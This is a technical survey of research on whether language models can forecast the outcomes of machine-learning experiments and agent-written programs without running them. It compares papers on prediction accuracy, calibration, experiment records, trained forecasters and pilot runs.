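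The forecasters didn't have that information, but they may have been able to recognise some of the changes that a proposer had designed to fail. Opus 5.5 beat the 74% mark by eight points, which is probably more than luck. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra beat it by too little to rule out luck, and the open-weight models fell below it.

### A leaked answer and a surprise

The largest gain among the paper's examples came from a task to predict which Reddit requests for free pizza would succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that records whether the giver's username is known. A known giver implies that somebody sent the pizza, so the column reveals part of the answer. The score improved by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had forecast a gain of 2.96σ, while Kimi K3 had forecast a drop of 0.54σ. Opus 5.5 seems to have detected the leak, which requires careful reading more than intuition about how training behaves.

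In the dog-breed task, the program fitted a simple classifier to features from an existing image network, then used it as the starting point for further training. GPT-6 Astra was asked for a harmful change and proposed making the classifier's regularisation, a penalty on large weights, ten times stronger. Opus 5.5 also expected this to do harm and forecast −1.29σ, but the score improved by 1.00σ. GPT-6 Astra had to supply a plausible motive for the change, and the argument it gave may have been right. It wrote that a stronger penalty suits a problem with 2,048 features and few labelled photos of each breed.

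Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments, but only 0.39 for dog breeds and 0.43 for scanned documents, the two image tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.02 for identifying leaves to 0.81 for a tabular data task.

Some of this variation is chance, because each task has at most 36 ideas. On 34 ideas, a forecaster with a true R² of 0.49 could easily score anywhere from 0.22 to 0.70. A single large outcome can also dominate a task. If the average change on the pizza task was close to zero, the username column alone supplied about a fifth of the variance. But sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the highest and lowest results, so a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will forecast on a new task.

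### Do the models underestimate large changes?

Every slope in the table is below 1. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2σ on average, and Kimi K3 about 0.5σ. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes.

The forecasts did understate the large effects, but that doesn't mean they were too cautious. Shrader, Thies and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in temperature forecasts in *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms*. The forecast was usually too cool for days that turned out very hot, and too warm for very cold days. Yet when they grouped the days by forecast temperature, the average error was zero. The hottest days tend to be those that turned out hotter than anyone could have predicted, so even an unbiased forecast will usually be too low for them.

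Someone deciding what to run sees only the forecast, so they need to know how large the actual gain is, on average, for a given predicted gain. This is the slope of a line fitted the other way round, with actual gains as a function of predicted ones. The two slopes multiply to R², so the second slope for Opus 5.5 is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 1σ, the actual gain averages about 0.8σ. The same calculation gives slopes of 0.72 for Fable 5.1, 0.68 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.72 for GLM-5.3 and 0.62 for Kimi K3.

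Judged by the slope of measured gains on predicted gains, all five models exaggerate. An unbiased forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49 in the table, which fits predicted gains on measured gains, and Opus 5.5 has 0.61. Noise in the measured gains also pulls the table's slopes towards zero, but it does not bias the slopes of measured gains on predicted gains.

A researcher using Opus 5.5 should therefore reduce its predicted gains by about a fifth before weighing them against the cost of a run. The pattern that Bansal and colleagues describe still matters to someone searching for rare, large gains, because running only the ideas with a predicted gain above 2σ will miss many that would have delivered 2σ.

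### Reasoning, context and who writes the code

Bansal and colleagues varied how long the models reasoned before answering. From the least reasoning to the most, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. The increase was clearly more than noise for GPT-6 Astra and nearly so for Opus 5.5. The two open-weight models did not improve. Wang and colleagues also found that more reasoning helped slightly, raising rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 in one setting, but past results helped far more.

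The three strongest models had a lower R² when they read only the idea, without the code diff. Adding the data card and sample rows to the prompt helped only Opus 5.5. Most of these differences were within the margin of error, and only Opus 5.5's total improvement from the idea alone to the fullest prompt was clearly larger.

A forecast made from the idea alone is meaningful only if different programmers would get similar results from that idea. As a check, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas on three tasks. The two versions scored within 0.25σ of each other for 58 ideas, including 25 with identical scores. Most of the large differences came from ideas that left important choices open or from failed implementations. In one kind of failure, a model set its own time limit, stopped training early and submitted a trivial prediction.

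A model that forecasts the results of its own ideas might favour them. Bansal and colleagues measured how far each forecast was above that model's usual level and compared this with the other four models' forecasts for the same idea. This controls for the quality of the idea and the model's general optimism. On average, models rated their own ideas 0.01σ higher than the other models did, with a 95% interval from −0.06σ to +0.08σ. Any favouritism is therefore too small to matter much when choosing what to run.

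### Why harmful ideas make forecasting look easier

Some of the code changes were designed to fail, unlike those an agent would propose when trying to improve a program. Including them made the outcomes more varied, and R² depends on that variety as well as on the forecaster's skill.

In Bansal and colleagues' linear fit, the actual gains account for 49% of the variance in Opus 5.5's predictions, and the other 51% is scatter. If the actual gains had half the standard deviation and the scatter stayed the same, the explained part would shrink to a quarter of its size, from 49 to about 12, and R² would fall to 12/(12 + 51), or 0.19. R² would be lower because the differences between code changes were smaller, even though the forecaster was no worse at reading code.

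Psychologists call this range restriction. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* (2024) gives the example of predicting college students' success at work from their intelligence. The correlation can be low simply because students differ less in intelligence than the whole population.

Bansal and colleagues do not report a separate R² for the ideas that were supposed to help, but their counts allow a rough estimate. About 67% of those ideas improved the score, compared with 19% of the ideas that were supposed to hurt. If the gains in each half were normally distributed with the same spread, dropping the half that was supposed to hurt would cut the overall standard deviation by about 17%. Opus 5.5's R² would then fall from 0.49 to about 0.40.

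The drop would be larger if part of the forecasters' accuracy came from recognising changes designed to fail. It would also be larger late in a search, when the agent has made the easy improvements and the remaining gains are small. On a single task there could be a rise instead, because one large success like the username column can make the effects of the helpful ideas vary more than those of the full set.

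Another set of experiments is consistent with a lower figure. Wang and colleagues' forecaster, the older Claude Opus 5, had an average rank correlation of 0.51 across five settings when it had no past results to read. An R² of 0.49 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.70. The models, tasks and measures all differ, so the spread of outcomes is only one possible reason for the gap.

Noise in the single run of each idea also lowers the measured R². Results from the 66 ideas with two implementations suggest that this noise was small compared with the spread of outcomes, at least on those three tasks. This evidence is weaker than it looks because two programs that use the same seed can get the same score even if a different seed would have changed both.

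The experiments were also small. Each run had to finish within 15 minutes on ordinary processors or a single GPU, and none trained a large language model. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of language model training on runs in which a code change took effect only after the first 20% of training. The forecasters saw that first part and a description of the change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 put all 36 pairs of runs in the right order, whereas picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right for only 46%. But a forecaster that assumed any change would hurt would also have got all 36 right, so the team added a second set of runs. They did not test small effects, and most ideas in Bansal and colleagues' data had only a small effect.

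## Choosing between finished programs without running them

Each of Bansal and colleagues' ideas changed one thing in a working program. Agents that enter machine learning contests write whole programs, so two candidates for the same task may share nothing except the data.

### How an agent searches for a program

AIDE, an agent that many later ones build on, treats a contest as a search through a tree of programs. It starts by drafting a few complete programs and running them. A language model reads each program's printed output to find out whether it crashed and what it scored. The program computes this score itself, on part of the training data that it has set aside for validation. AIDE then picks a program from the tree and has a language model rewrite it to fix a crash or improve a working version. It runs the new program, adds it to the tree and repeats. When time runs out, AIDE submits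 the program with the best validation score, and the benchmark grades the submission on a hidden test set.

Every step requires a run, which can take up to nine hours on MLE-bench, and most runs achieve little. Ko and colleagues logged searches in which a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote AIDE's code. In eight hours, the agent ran about 145 programs, of which 84% crashed and 13% finished cleanly. The other 3% hit the time limit and took up half of the total running time.

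A forecaster can save time by recognising programs that will fail or by picking the best of those that will work, which are quite different skills.

### Reasoning about how a program would train

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the second skill in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* They collected 1,329 working programs that AIDE and a related agent, AutoMind, had written for 26 MLE-bench tasks. They removed duplicates and limited how many programs could use the same popular method, which left 895. They then paired programs for the same task and discarded pairs that were too close to call, which left 18,438 pairs. The data contains no programs that crashed, so the forecaster only has to judge which of two working programs will do better on the test set.

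Which program is better depends on the data, and most of these datasets are too large to fit in a prompt. The team therefore gave the forecaster a report on each dataset. GPT-5.1 writes a script that computes basic statistics, and a person checks that it ran without errors. GPT-5.1 then turns the output into advice. If 91.5% of the examples belong to one class, the report warns about the imbalance and recommends against plain accuracy as the metric. The paper calls this a verified report, but the person checks only the script's output, not the advice.

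With the report, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program in 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 in 58.8%. Always choosing the program that a language model rated more complex was right in 50.8% of pairs.

The forecaster scored 56.7% with only the task description and the code, 59.0% with the raw statistics added, and 61.3% with the written report. It scored 56.8% with a report on the wrong dataset, so the improvement came from what the report contained. Reasoning before answering helped about as much as the report did. On a smaller set of 2,292 pairs, DeepSeek scored 61.3% with reasoning and 55.9% when it had to answer directly.

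In one example, the task was to predict how people would rate questions and answers, and the forecaster had to choose between an elaborate neural network and LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. The report showed that there were only about 5,500 training examples, so the forecaster reasoned that the network would overfit and correctly chose LightGBM.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. DeepSeek was right on 76% of pairs for matching patent phrases but on only 39% for predicting types of forest cover, which is worse than chance. The overall figure is also less certain than it would be with 18,438 independent pairs. Many tasks have 50 programs, so misjudging one program can affect up to 49 pairs.

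DeepSeek picked the better of two programs 61.3% of the time and the best of five 31.1% of the time, which Zheng and colleagues describe as a sharp drop. The accuracy of random guessing also drops, from 50% to 20%, and DeepSeek's rank correlation hardly changed, at 0.24 for pairs and 0.22 for lists of five. Its judgement seems about equally weak in both cases, with lower accuracy on lists of five because there are more programs to choose from.

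Even when both programs were run, the one with the better validation score had the better test score in only 72.2% of pairs. The validation data may be small or unlike the test data, and an agent that keeps choosing the highest validation score will sometimes choose a program that scored well by chance. A forecaster that replaces these runs is therefore competing with a method that is about 72% accurate.

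### Ten proposals, one run

Zheng and colleagues built their forecaster into an agent called ForeAgent. AIDE writes one improved program and runs it, whereas ForeAgent writes ten, has DeepSeek compare them in pairs, and runs only the top candidate. The agent acts on a comparison only if DeepSeek reports a confidence of at least 0.7. A wrong comparison can waste the run or discard a good program, but the score that guides the next step still comes from a real run.

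In a comparison on five scientific tasks, ForeAgent and AIDE each ran three times per task with a 12-hour limit. On average, ForeAgent reached its peak performance in about a sixth of the time AIDE took. It also explored 3.2 times as many programs.

ForeAgent's final programs beat 73.9% of the human contestants on average, compared with 69.5% for AIDE's. About four-fifths of this gain came from one task, recognising cacti in aerial photographs, where the share of contestants beaten rose from 69.8% to 87.7%. Ko and colleagues note that 150 teams have a perfect score of 1.0 on that task's leaderboard and that a score of 0.99996 beats only 87.7% of entries. A tiny improvement in the program could therefore account for the whole increase on this task.

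The team also tried running the top two candidates instead of one, and the share of contestants beaten fell to 64.2%, lower than AIDE's. They attribute the drop to noisy validation scores, since an agent that runs more programs has more chances to be misled by them. With three runs per task, the drop could also be due to chance.

### Learning the verdict from past runs

An agent choosing between two programs only needs to know which will score higher. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a forecaster should learn this directly from the results of real runs, without first predicting what each run would look like. Their forecaster, ForeCritic, is a 9-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 of Zheng and colleagues' pairs. It reads the task, the data report and both programs, and outputs the probability that each program would score higher. It writes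 no text, so a comparison takes about a second.

On 12,438 pairs not used in training, ForeCritic was right 79.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the same model before this training. But the training and test pairs use the same 895 programs, and each program appeared in an average of about 11 training pairs. ForeCritic could have learned which programs usually win and used that to predict many of the test pairs.

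ForeCritic was 71.5% accurate on the 501 test pairs in which neither program had appeared in training. This is the better guide to how it would do in a search, where every candidate is new. The untrained model also did worse than usual on these pairs, at 48.1%, so they may be harder.

The 79.4% is higher than the 72.2% accuracy of picking the program with the better real validation score, measured on the full set of pairs. A forecaster trained on test scores can exceed 72.2%, which Zheng and colleagues had suggested was a ceiling for forecasts, because it can learn which kinds of program do better on the test set than expected from their validation scores.

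All 26 tasks appear in the training data, so these figures are weak evidence of accuracy on new tasks. The closest thing to a test on new tasks used 48 programs from ten tasks in MLE-Dojo, another collection of contests, though one of the ten was also in the training data. ForeCritic judged 91 pairs in both orders, and 70.3% of its answers were right, compared with 63.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without reasoning. The difference is not statistically significant. ForeCritic got 53 pairs right in both orders, and DeepSeek got 50.

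ForeCritic's probabilities are well calibrated on familiar tasks. In 38% of the test pairs, it gave one program a probability of at least 0.9 of winning, and 95% of those predictions were correct. An agent could accept these predictions and run the programs only when ForeCritic's probability is lower. On the MLE-Dojo pairs, half of the predictions had a probability of at least 0.7, and 80% of those were correct.

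### Why an imagined run adds no evidence

Lee and colleagues also prove that imagining the run can't raise the best accuracy that the inputs allow. Suppose a forecaster reads only the task, the data report and the code of programs A and B, and that, given these inputs, A has a 70% chance of winning. The best possible forecaster picks A and is right 70% of the time.

Now suppose that a forecaster first writes out an imagined run, z, and then chooses the program that did better in it. It has produced z from X, perhaps with some random sampling, and has not seen the real run. If z leads it to pick A with probability π, its chance of being right is 0.7π + 0.3(1 − π). This is 62% when π is 0.8, and it can never exceed 70%. More generally, if candidate k wins with probability η_k(X) and the forecaster picks it with probability π_k(X), then

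Σ π_k(X) η_k(X) ≤ max η_k(X).

Longer reasoning or a more detailed simulation only changes the π's. The proof assumes that the forecaster gathers no new evidence about the outcome. One of Foster and colleagues' forecasters can do a pilot run, which breaks this assumption because it is a small real experiment.

The theorem concerns the best possible use of X, which no real model achieves. The number 8,633 completely determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but most people would need to try some divisions to find them. The divisions are useful even though they add no evidence. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Kolter and Wilson, 2026) formalizes this idea with a measure of how much an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. By this measure, computation can create information that such an observer can use, even though a deterministic calculation can't create any in the classical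 sense.

Imagining the run could therefore help or hurt a finite forecaster. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as a question for experiments. The results so far are mixed. Reasoning raised DeepSeek's accuracy by more than five points in tests by Zheng and colleagues, but in tests by Lee and colleagues it raised Qwen3.5-9B's only from 52.8% to 53.1%.

The theorem also gives ForeCritic no advantage over a forecaster that imagines the run and has trained on the same results, because the same limit applies to both. The general-purpose models that ForeCritic beat had not trained on those results, so its lead could come entirely from learning on real runs. The paper has no comparison that separates the effect of that training from the effect of predicting the verdict directly.

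Lee and colleagues give a reason to expect harm from imagined runs. A program's output consists mostly of progress messages, so a model trained to reproduce all of it may learn the messages well and the score badly. In their extreme example, program A succeeds with probability 0.8 and program B with probability 0.3. Each also prints ten irrelevant yes-or-no values, which are "yes" with probability 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. A model that can store only one probability per program, covering success and all ten values, would learn the averages, (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11 ≈ 0.16 for A and (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11 ≈ 0.85 for B. It would always pick B, the worse program. Language models can represent far more than one number per program, so the example shows only that the problem is possible.

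The paper also points out that predicting the winner has its own drawback. Suppose A always scores 0.60, while B scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and zero otherwise. B wins slightly more often, so a forecaster that predicts winners would recommend it, even though its average score is only 0.31.

### Faster agents, with scores that are hard to compare

Lee and colleagues put ForeCritic into three agents and tested them on ten MLE-Dojo tasks. In AIDE and ML-Master, another agent that searches a tree of programs, ForeCritic replaced every run during the search, so only the final program ran, with up to two repairs if it failed. In ForeAgent, ForeCritic replaced the language model that compares candidates.

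| Agent | Mean time, original | Mean time, ForeCritic | Reduction | Mean score, original | Mean score, ForeCritic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDE | 3,164 s | 725 s | 4.4 times | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| ML-Master | 3,711 s | 497 s | 7.5 times | 0.616 | 0.609 |
| ForeAgent | 4,111 s | 884 s | 4.7 times | 0.527 | 0.607 |

AIDE saved time mostly by skipping runs, which an inaccurate forecaster also makes possible. With Jev, a general-purpose decision model that is right on 56% of pairs, AIDE took 738 seconds, almost the same as with ForeCritic. Greater accuracy should improve the final programs, and the mean scores of all three agents were lower with Jev, between 0.47 and 0.50. Generating more candidates is an inefficient way to make up for low accuracy. In an idealised calculation, a judge that is right on 61.5% of pairs needs 907 candidates to match the result that a judge as accurate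 as ForeCritic gets from 8.

But the mean scores are a weak measure of quality. They average metrics with different scales, and on three of the ten tasks a lower score is better, so a higher mean could come from worse programs. Each agent ran only once per task, and the paper doesn't give the original agents' scores on individual tasks. The experiment shows that ForeCritic saves a lot of time, but not that the programs are as good as the original agents' programs.

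### Predicting everything a program prints

Ko and colleagues chose the opposite design for MLE-World, the small model whose score predictions the previous section described. It reads the program, the list of installed software, an overview of the data and the time limit, and predicts the whole terminal output. It first predicts which type of error will occur, if any, then the messages the program will print, and finally the validation score and whether the program will produce a file to submit.

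MLE-World's predicted output matched the real one on 77.9% of 1,700 held-out programs, compared with 41.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the better of two general-purpose models. Copying the output of the most similar program in the training data produced a match on 28.0%. Another language model judged whether the outputs matched. For a crash, both outputs had to point to the same repair, so "column *age* is missing" did not match "column *target* is missing". For a clean run, the final scores could differ by up to 15%. The judging model agreed with human labels on 96.7% of 120 cases.

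MLE-World did best when the outcome was visible in the code. It identified every syntax error, but it matched the output of only 46% of programs that ran out of time. Predicting a timeout requires estimating the running time from the size of the model and the data.

These programs were new, but they came from tasks in the training data. On 300 programs from three tasks outside the training data, MLE-World matched 53.3% of outputs and DeepSeek 42.1%. DeepSeek was slightly better at identifying the type of error, at 63.7% against 60.3%. MLE-World has evidently learned something general about how programs fail, but a good part of its advantage comes from having trained on the same tasks.

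At each step of the search, the agent writes four candidate programs, predicts their outputs and chooses one. It then checks the confidence of the prediction, which is the probability that MLE-World gives to its predicted error type, with "no error" counted as a type. If the confidence is high enough, the agent skips the run and treats the predicted output as real.

The gate has a few exceptions. The agent always runs a program with a new best predicted score, because it can only submit a program that it has tested. It never runs a program that MLE-World predicts will time out. Ko and colleagues also set a higher threshold for skipping predicted crashes than for skipping predicted successes. Programs predicted to crash usually stop within seconds, so running them takes little time and gives the exact error message.

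The team tried five ways of using the predictions on 17 tasks, with three 12-hour searches per task. Each score below is the average percentage of leaderboard entries beaten.

| How the agent uses the predictions | Score, no gate | Score, with gate | Hours of real runs, with gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all (plain AIDE) | 45.4 | – | 9.9 (no gate) |
| Revises one program repeatedly, then picks the best version | 51.3 | 55.4 | 5.7 |
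| Compares candidates in pairs | 47.1 | 48.3 | 5.1 |
| Combines the candidates into a new program | 47.5 | 52.1 | 4.8 |
| Takes the best predicted score | 50.2 | 52.9 | 6.0 |
| Takes the best predicted score, with a bonus for uncertainty | 52.1 | 51.1 | 6.2 |

All five did better than plain AIDE, but most of the differences are uncertain. Without the gate, only the gain from the uncertainty bonus (6.7 points, with a standard error of 2.5) is clearly more than noise. The time saved is more certain. The gate cut the hours of real runs by 30–40%, with no clear loss of quality. In a separate eight-hour test, skipping runs at random reached the same score as the gate but needed 5.5 hours of runs instead of 4.5.

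### Choosing a program and repairing one

Ko and colleagues also examined which part of the predictions helps. They took 153 points from recorded searches, had the small coding model write four candidate programs at each one, and ran them all. Programs that produced no valid submission scored zero. A candidate picked at random beat 10.9% of the leaderboard on average. Picking at random among those that MLE-World predicted would work raised this to 16.4%. Choosing the one with the best predicted score from that group added only 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8. Running all four and choosing by their real validation scores gave 19.8%.

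Almost 90% of the improvement in selection therefore came from avoiding programs that would fail. ForeCritic could not learn to do this, because every program in its training data worked.

Predicting which programs will fail is more useful when a weaker model writes the code. Most of Qwen3.5-9B's programs crashed, but when stronger models wrote the code for Bansal and colleagues, failed runs and unusable forecasts together removed only 19 of 288 ideas. An agent built on a strong model therefore mostly has to choose between programs that work, and ForeCritic's training is better suited to that choice.

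A predicted error message might also help an agent repair a program without running it, which a bare verdict can't do, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the agent revised one program three times and then chose among the versions, the result beat 15.3% of the leaderboard with predicted outputs and 10.4% with no feedback, a difference that could be noise. The benefit was clearest when the agent combined four candidates into a new program. The new program beat 14.0% of the leaderboard when the agent had only the candidates' code and 20.6% when it also had their predicted outputs.

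Real outputs did no better than predicted ones in either test. That is encouraging for MLE-World, but the small coding model may also have been unable to make much use of the real outputs' extra accuracy.

Predicting a program's whole output does not seem to make a forecaster worse at predicting its score or whether there will be a submission. Ko and colleagues trained versions of the same model on the same runs and changed only what it had to predict. When both versions gave a score, 90% of scores from the version that predicted only those two things were within a tenth of the real one, compared with 89% for the full version. But the narrower version gave a score for only 77.0% of the programs that had one, compared with 89.5% for the full version, so it would have dismissed more than twice as many working programs.

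A version that predicted the printed output, without separate fields for the error type and score, reached 84.3%. Writing out the expected messages seems to help a model of this size predict whether a program will finish. This result is compatible with Lee and colleagues' theorem, because a 4-billion-parameter model is far from the limit. But it counts against their worry that progress messages crowd out the score. The test used only 450 programs and one training run per version, and it measured predictions for single programs. Nobody has compared the two designs on pairs of programs with the same model and training runs.

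The two forecasters also need very different amounts of training data. ForeCritic learned from at most 895 programs, or about 34 per task. MLE-World learned from 497,056 runs on 17 tasks, or about 29,000 per task, which is far more runs than it could save in a single search. Training such a forecaster makes sense when the runs already exist or when many later searches will be run on the same task. Plain AIDE had no access to those runs, and Ko and colleagues have not tested how well it would do if it could look up the best earlier programs.

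## Giving the model past results and small trial runs

ForeCritic and MLE-World were trained on past runs. A general-purpose model can instead read the results of past runs in its prompt before it makes a forecast. It can also gather new evidence with a small trial run. Bansal and colleagues gave their forecasters neither past results nor trial runs, because they wanted to measure what a model knows before it sees any results.

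### Experiment records from nine settings

Wang and colleagues ran the largest test of past results as an input. Their 2,653 experiment records took 171,862 H100 GPU-hours to produce and cover nine settings. Six involve pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. The models in these six are small, with roughly 100 to 190 million parameters. Two settings involve post-training, which improves a pretrained model at tasks such as mathematics or coding, and one involves inference, or running the finished model. Each record describes the setting and includes the change tested, as a code diff or a new configuration, along with the raw measurements and the gain.

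The team defines a forecast as

ĝ = M(E, a, H) ≈ median of g(s), with s drawn from E(· | a).

Here E is the setting, which includes the reference system, the data, the compute budget and the test. The proposed change is a, and H is the list of past records that the forecaster may read. A real run of the change would end in a state s, which varies between runs, and g(s) is the gain measured in that state. M is the language model and ĝ is its forecast of the gain.

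Wang and colleagues compared three versions of H: no records, records from the same setting, and records only from other settings. They used Claude Opus 5 as the forecaster in all three cases and never changed its weights. Its prompt can hold a million tokens, enough for hundreds of complete records.

Two simple statistical methods also used the same records. Nearest-neighbour regression finds the past changes most similar to the new one and predicts their median gain. Ridge regression predicts the gain from a weighted sum of the change's features, with a penalty on large weights to reduce fitting to noise.

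### Records from the same setting

With records from the same setting, the mean rank correlation between predicted and actual gains rose from 0.51 to 0.77.

| Setting | Records shown | Changes to forecast | Claude, no records | Nearest neighbours | Ridge | Claude with records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining, OLMo3-100M | 320 | 160 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Pretraining, diffusion model | 536 | 125 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
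| Post-training, mathematics | 180 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Post-training, code | 34 | 115 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Inference speed | 457 | 98 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

With records, the simple methods averaged 0.56 and 0.60, ranking changes better than Claude did without records. Claude with records beat both methods in every setting. In the code setting, 34 records were enough for a clear improvement, although nearest-neighbour regression did badly with so few.

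Some of this improvement may come from looking up almost identical experiments. The paper describes removing near-duplicates of the test changes only when the records came from other settings. Such lookups would not be a flaw in practice, since a researcher's next idea often resembles an earlier one, but they make the table weaker evidence about wholly new ideas.

The records also made the predicted sizes more accurate, cutting the average error in the mathematics setting from 1.58 to 0.91 percentage points. If every change is as noisy as the reference model, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.586 points, even a perfect forecaster would miss by about 0.47 points on average. On that assumption, the records removed about 60% of the avoidable error.

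### Records from other settings

A new project has no records of its own, so Wang and colleagues tested whether records from other projects help. They took each of five of the pretraining settings in turn as the target. Claude read 244 records from the other four and forecast 71 changes in the target. The metric was bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of the test text, so lower is better.

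The mean rank correlation rose from 0.63 without records to 0.73 with them. It rose in all five settings, but the 95% interval for the increase excluded zero in only three. The average error fell by just 7%, so these records improved the ranking of the forecasts more than their numerical accuracy.

The simple methods did much worse here, with mean rank correlations of 0.36 for nearest neighbours and 0.25 for ridge regression. A failed prediction about a variant of the Muon optimizer shows why. An optimizer is the rule that determines how training updates a model's weights. Nearest-neighbour regression predicted that the variant would improve the score of Nanochat, a small open language model, by 0.018 bits per byte, because the change had improved the score in most of the similar records. But Nanochat's reference system already used Muon, so the variant could not bring the benefit of switching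 to Muon, and the score got worse by 0.036. Claude, without reading any records, had predicted that it would get worse by 0.035.

To use a gain recorded in one setting to predict results in another, the forecaster has to work out what the change would replace in the new setting. Over all 71 changes in Nanochat, nearest-neighbour regression on the records had a rank correlation of −0.17. Claude's rank correlation was 0.57 without the records and 0.71 with them.

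### Choosing three candidates out of sixteen

To measure regret, Wang and colleagues divided the test changes into random groups of 16 and let each method choose three from each group. The settings use different units, so the table gives regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing three at random.

| Setting | Claude, no records | Nearest neighbours | Ridge | Claude with records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
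| Pretraining, OLMo3-100M | 21% | 14% | 16% | 5% |
| Pretraining, diffusion model | 29% | 16% | 50% | 4% |
| Post-training, mathematics | 55% | 47% | 52% | 33% |
| Post-training, code | 53% | 51% | 37% | 20% |
| Inference speed | 84% | 38% | 48% | 59% |
| Five pretraining settings, records from elsewhere | 23% | 42% | 44% | 11% |

Giving Claude records from the same setting cut its regret by 58% on average, and records from other settings cut it by 52%. Nearest-neighbour regression with records from the same setting beat Claude without records in all five settings. It takes almost no compute, so it is worth trying for anyone who has such records.

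For inference speed, it also beat Claude with records, as did ridge regression, even though Claude had the best rank correlation and a tenth of the others' average error. In this setting, a configuration that harms the model's output too much counts as having zero speed. Claude may have learned to recognise these failures, which produce very large losses, without getting better at telling the good configurations apart.

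Records from elsewhere also did not help in one pretraining setting, Marin. Claude's regret there was 0.00074 bits per byte without records and 0.00079 with them, and both simple methods did slightly worse.

The absolute differences are small. Averaged over the five pretraining settings, regret was 0.0111 bits per byte for random choice, 0.0025 for Claude without records and 0.0012 for Claude with records from elsewhere. Claude's general knowledge alone removed more than three-quarters of the regret. Adding records removed a further 0.0013, less than half the standard deviation between seeds (0.0034 to 0.0057), so a single run could not show the difference between the candidates chosen with and without records.

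### Eight rounds of choosing

Wang and colleagues also simulated longer searches in the OLMo3-100M setting, each lasting eight rounds. Each round added 16 new candidates, and the forecaster chose three to run from all those still available, for a total of 24 runs per search. The team had already run every candidate, so choosing one just revealed its result.

Averaged over five searches, starting with 244 records from the same setting raised the best gain found by 15.8%, and starting with 244 records from the other settings raised it by 11.6%. These increases are smaller than one might expect from the cuts in regret, partly because the forecaster that started with no records still received the results of its own choices, and had 21 of them by the last round. The five searches drew their candidates from the same pool of 231 changes, so they are not independent tests.

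In the same setting, adding records helped more than using a better model or more reasoning. Across 13 language models, rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them. The worst model with records, Mistral-Large-3, did slightly better than the best model without them. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65 at its highest reasoning effort without records and 0.89 at its lowest effort with 320 records. The team ran these comparisons only in this setting, where records helped more than in either post-training setting.

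In the simulation, every candidate was a change to the same fixed reference, whereas an agent in a real search usually keeps each improvement and builds on it. *Rehearse* (2026) tested forecasts in such cumulative searches and found that a model without memory chose much better than chance early on but became less reliable as accepted changes accumulated. A memory focused on relevant past outcomes restored its accuracy late in the search, while less focused histories did worse. A long list of records may therefore need filtering before it goes into the prompt.

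### A tournament among fifteen programs

Foster and colleagues gave the forecaster records from the search in progress. Their agent, AIRA-dojo, builds a tree of programs much as AIDE does. At each step, it writes 15 new versions of the program with the highest validation score. The forecaster compares them in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. For each comparison, the forecaster reads the plans and code of both programs, along with earlier working programs from the tree and their validation scores.

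The open model Qwen3.6-27B both wrote and compared the programs, so a stronger judge can't explain any improvement. The team tested the agent on AIRS-Bench, a set of tasks taken from machine learning papers. Each task's scores are scaled so that 0 is the worst result of any agent and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent chose among 15 programs | Mean score after 24 hours | Hours to reach 0.684 |
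| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| Forecaster that only reads | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| Forecaster that also makes pilot runs | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| Oracle: runs all 15, keeps the best validation score | 0.748 | – |

The oracle shows the result of always choosing the option with the best validation score. It is not a practical method, because it needs 15 runs at each step and the experiment counted only one of them. The forecaster that only reads closed 42% of the gap between random choice and the oracle, and the one with pilot runs closed 70%.

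The improvement over random choice is probably real but not very consistent. A randomly chosen run of the agent with either forecaster beat a randomly chosen run without one about 59% of the time. The lower ends of the 95% intervals were 50.7% for the forecaster that only reads and 50.2% for the one with pilots. The hours in the table also exclude the time the language model spent making comparisons. For the forecaster that only reads, this was 40 minutes in each 24-hour search, and including it lowers the score from 0.711 to 0.708.

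The score also depends on how good the individual choices were. Foster and colleagues later ran all 15 candidates from each step and measured how far the chosen program scored above the average. Searches where this margin was larger tended to end with higher scores, with a correlation of 0.55.

### Five minutes of evidence

To measure accuracy directly, Foster and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of programs from old searches on 40 other tasks. Without pilot runs, GPT-5 chose correctly in 64.7% of pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each did in about 67.4%. A majority vote of the three reached 68.0%. Accuracy rose to 69.4% when Claude read all three models' arguments and made the final decision.

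Pilot runs helped far more. GPT-5 reached 78.5% when it could experiment for five minutes on one H200 chip, 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours. Most of the gain came from the first five minutes, which added 14 percentage points.

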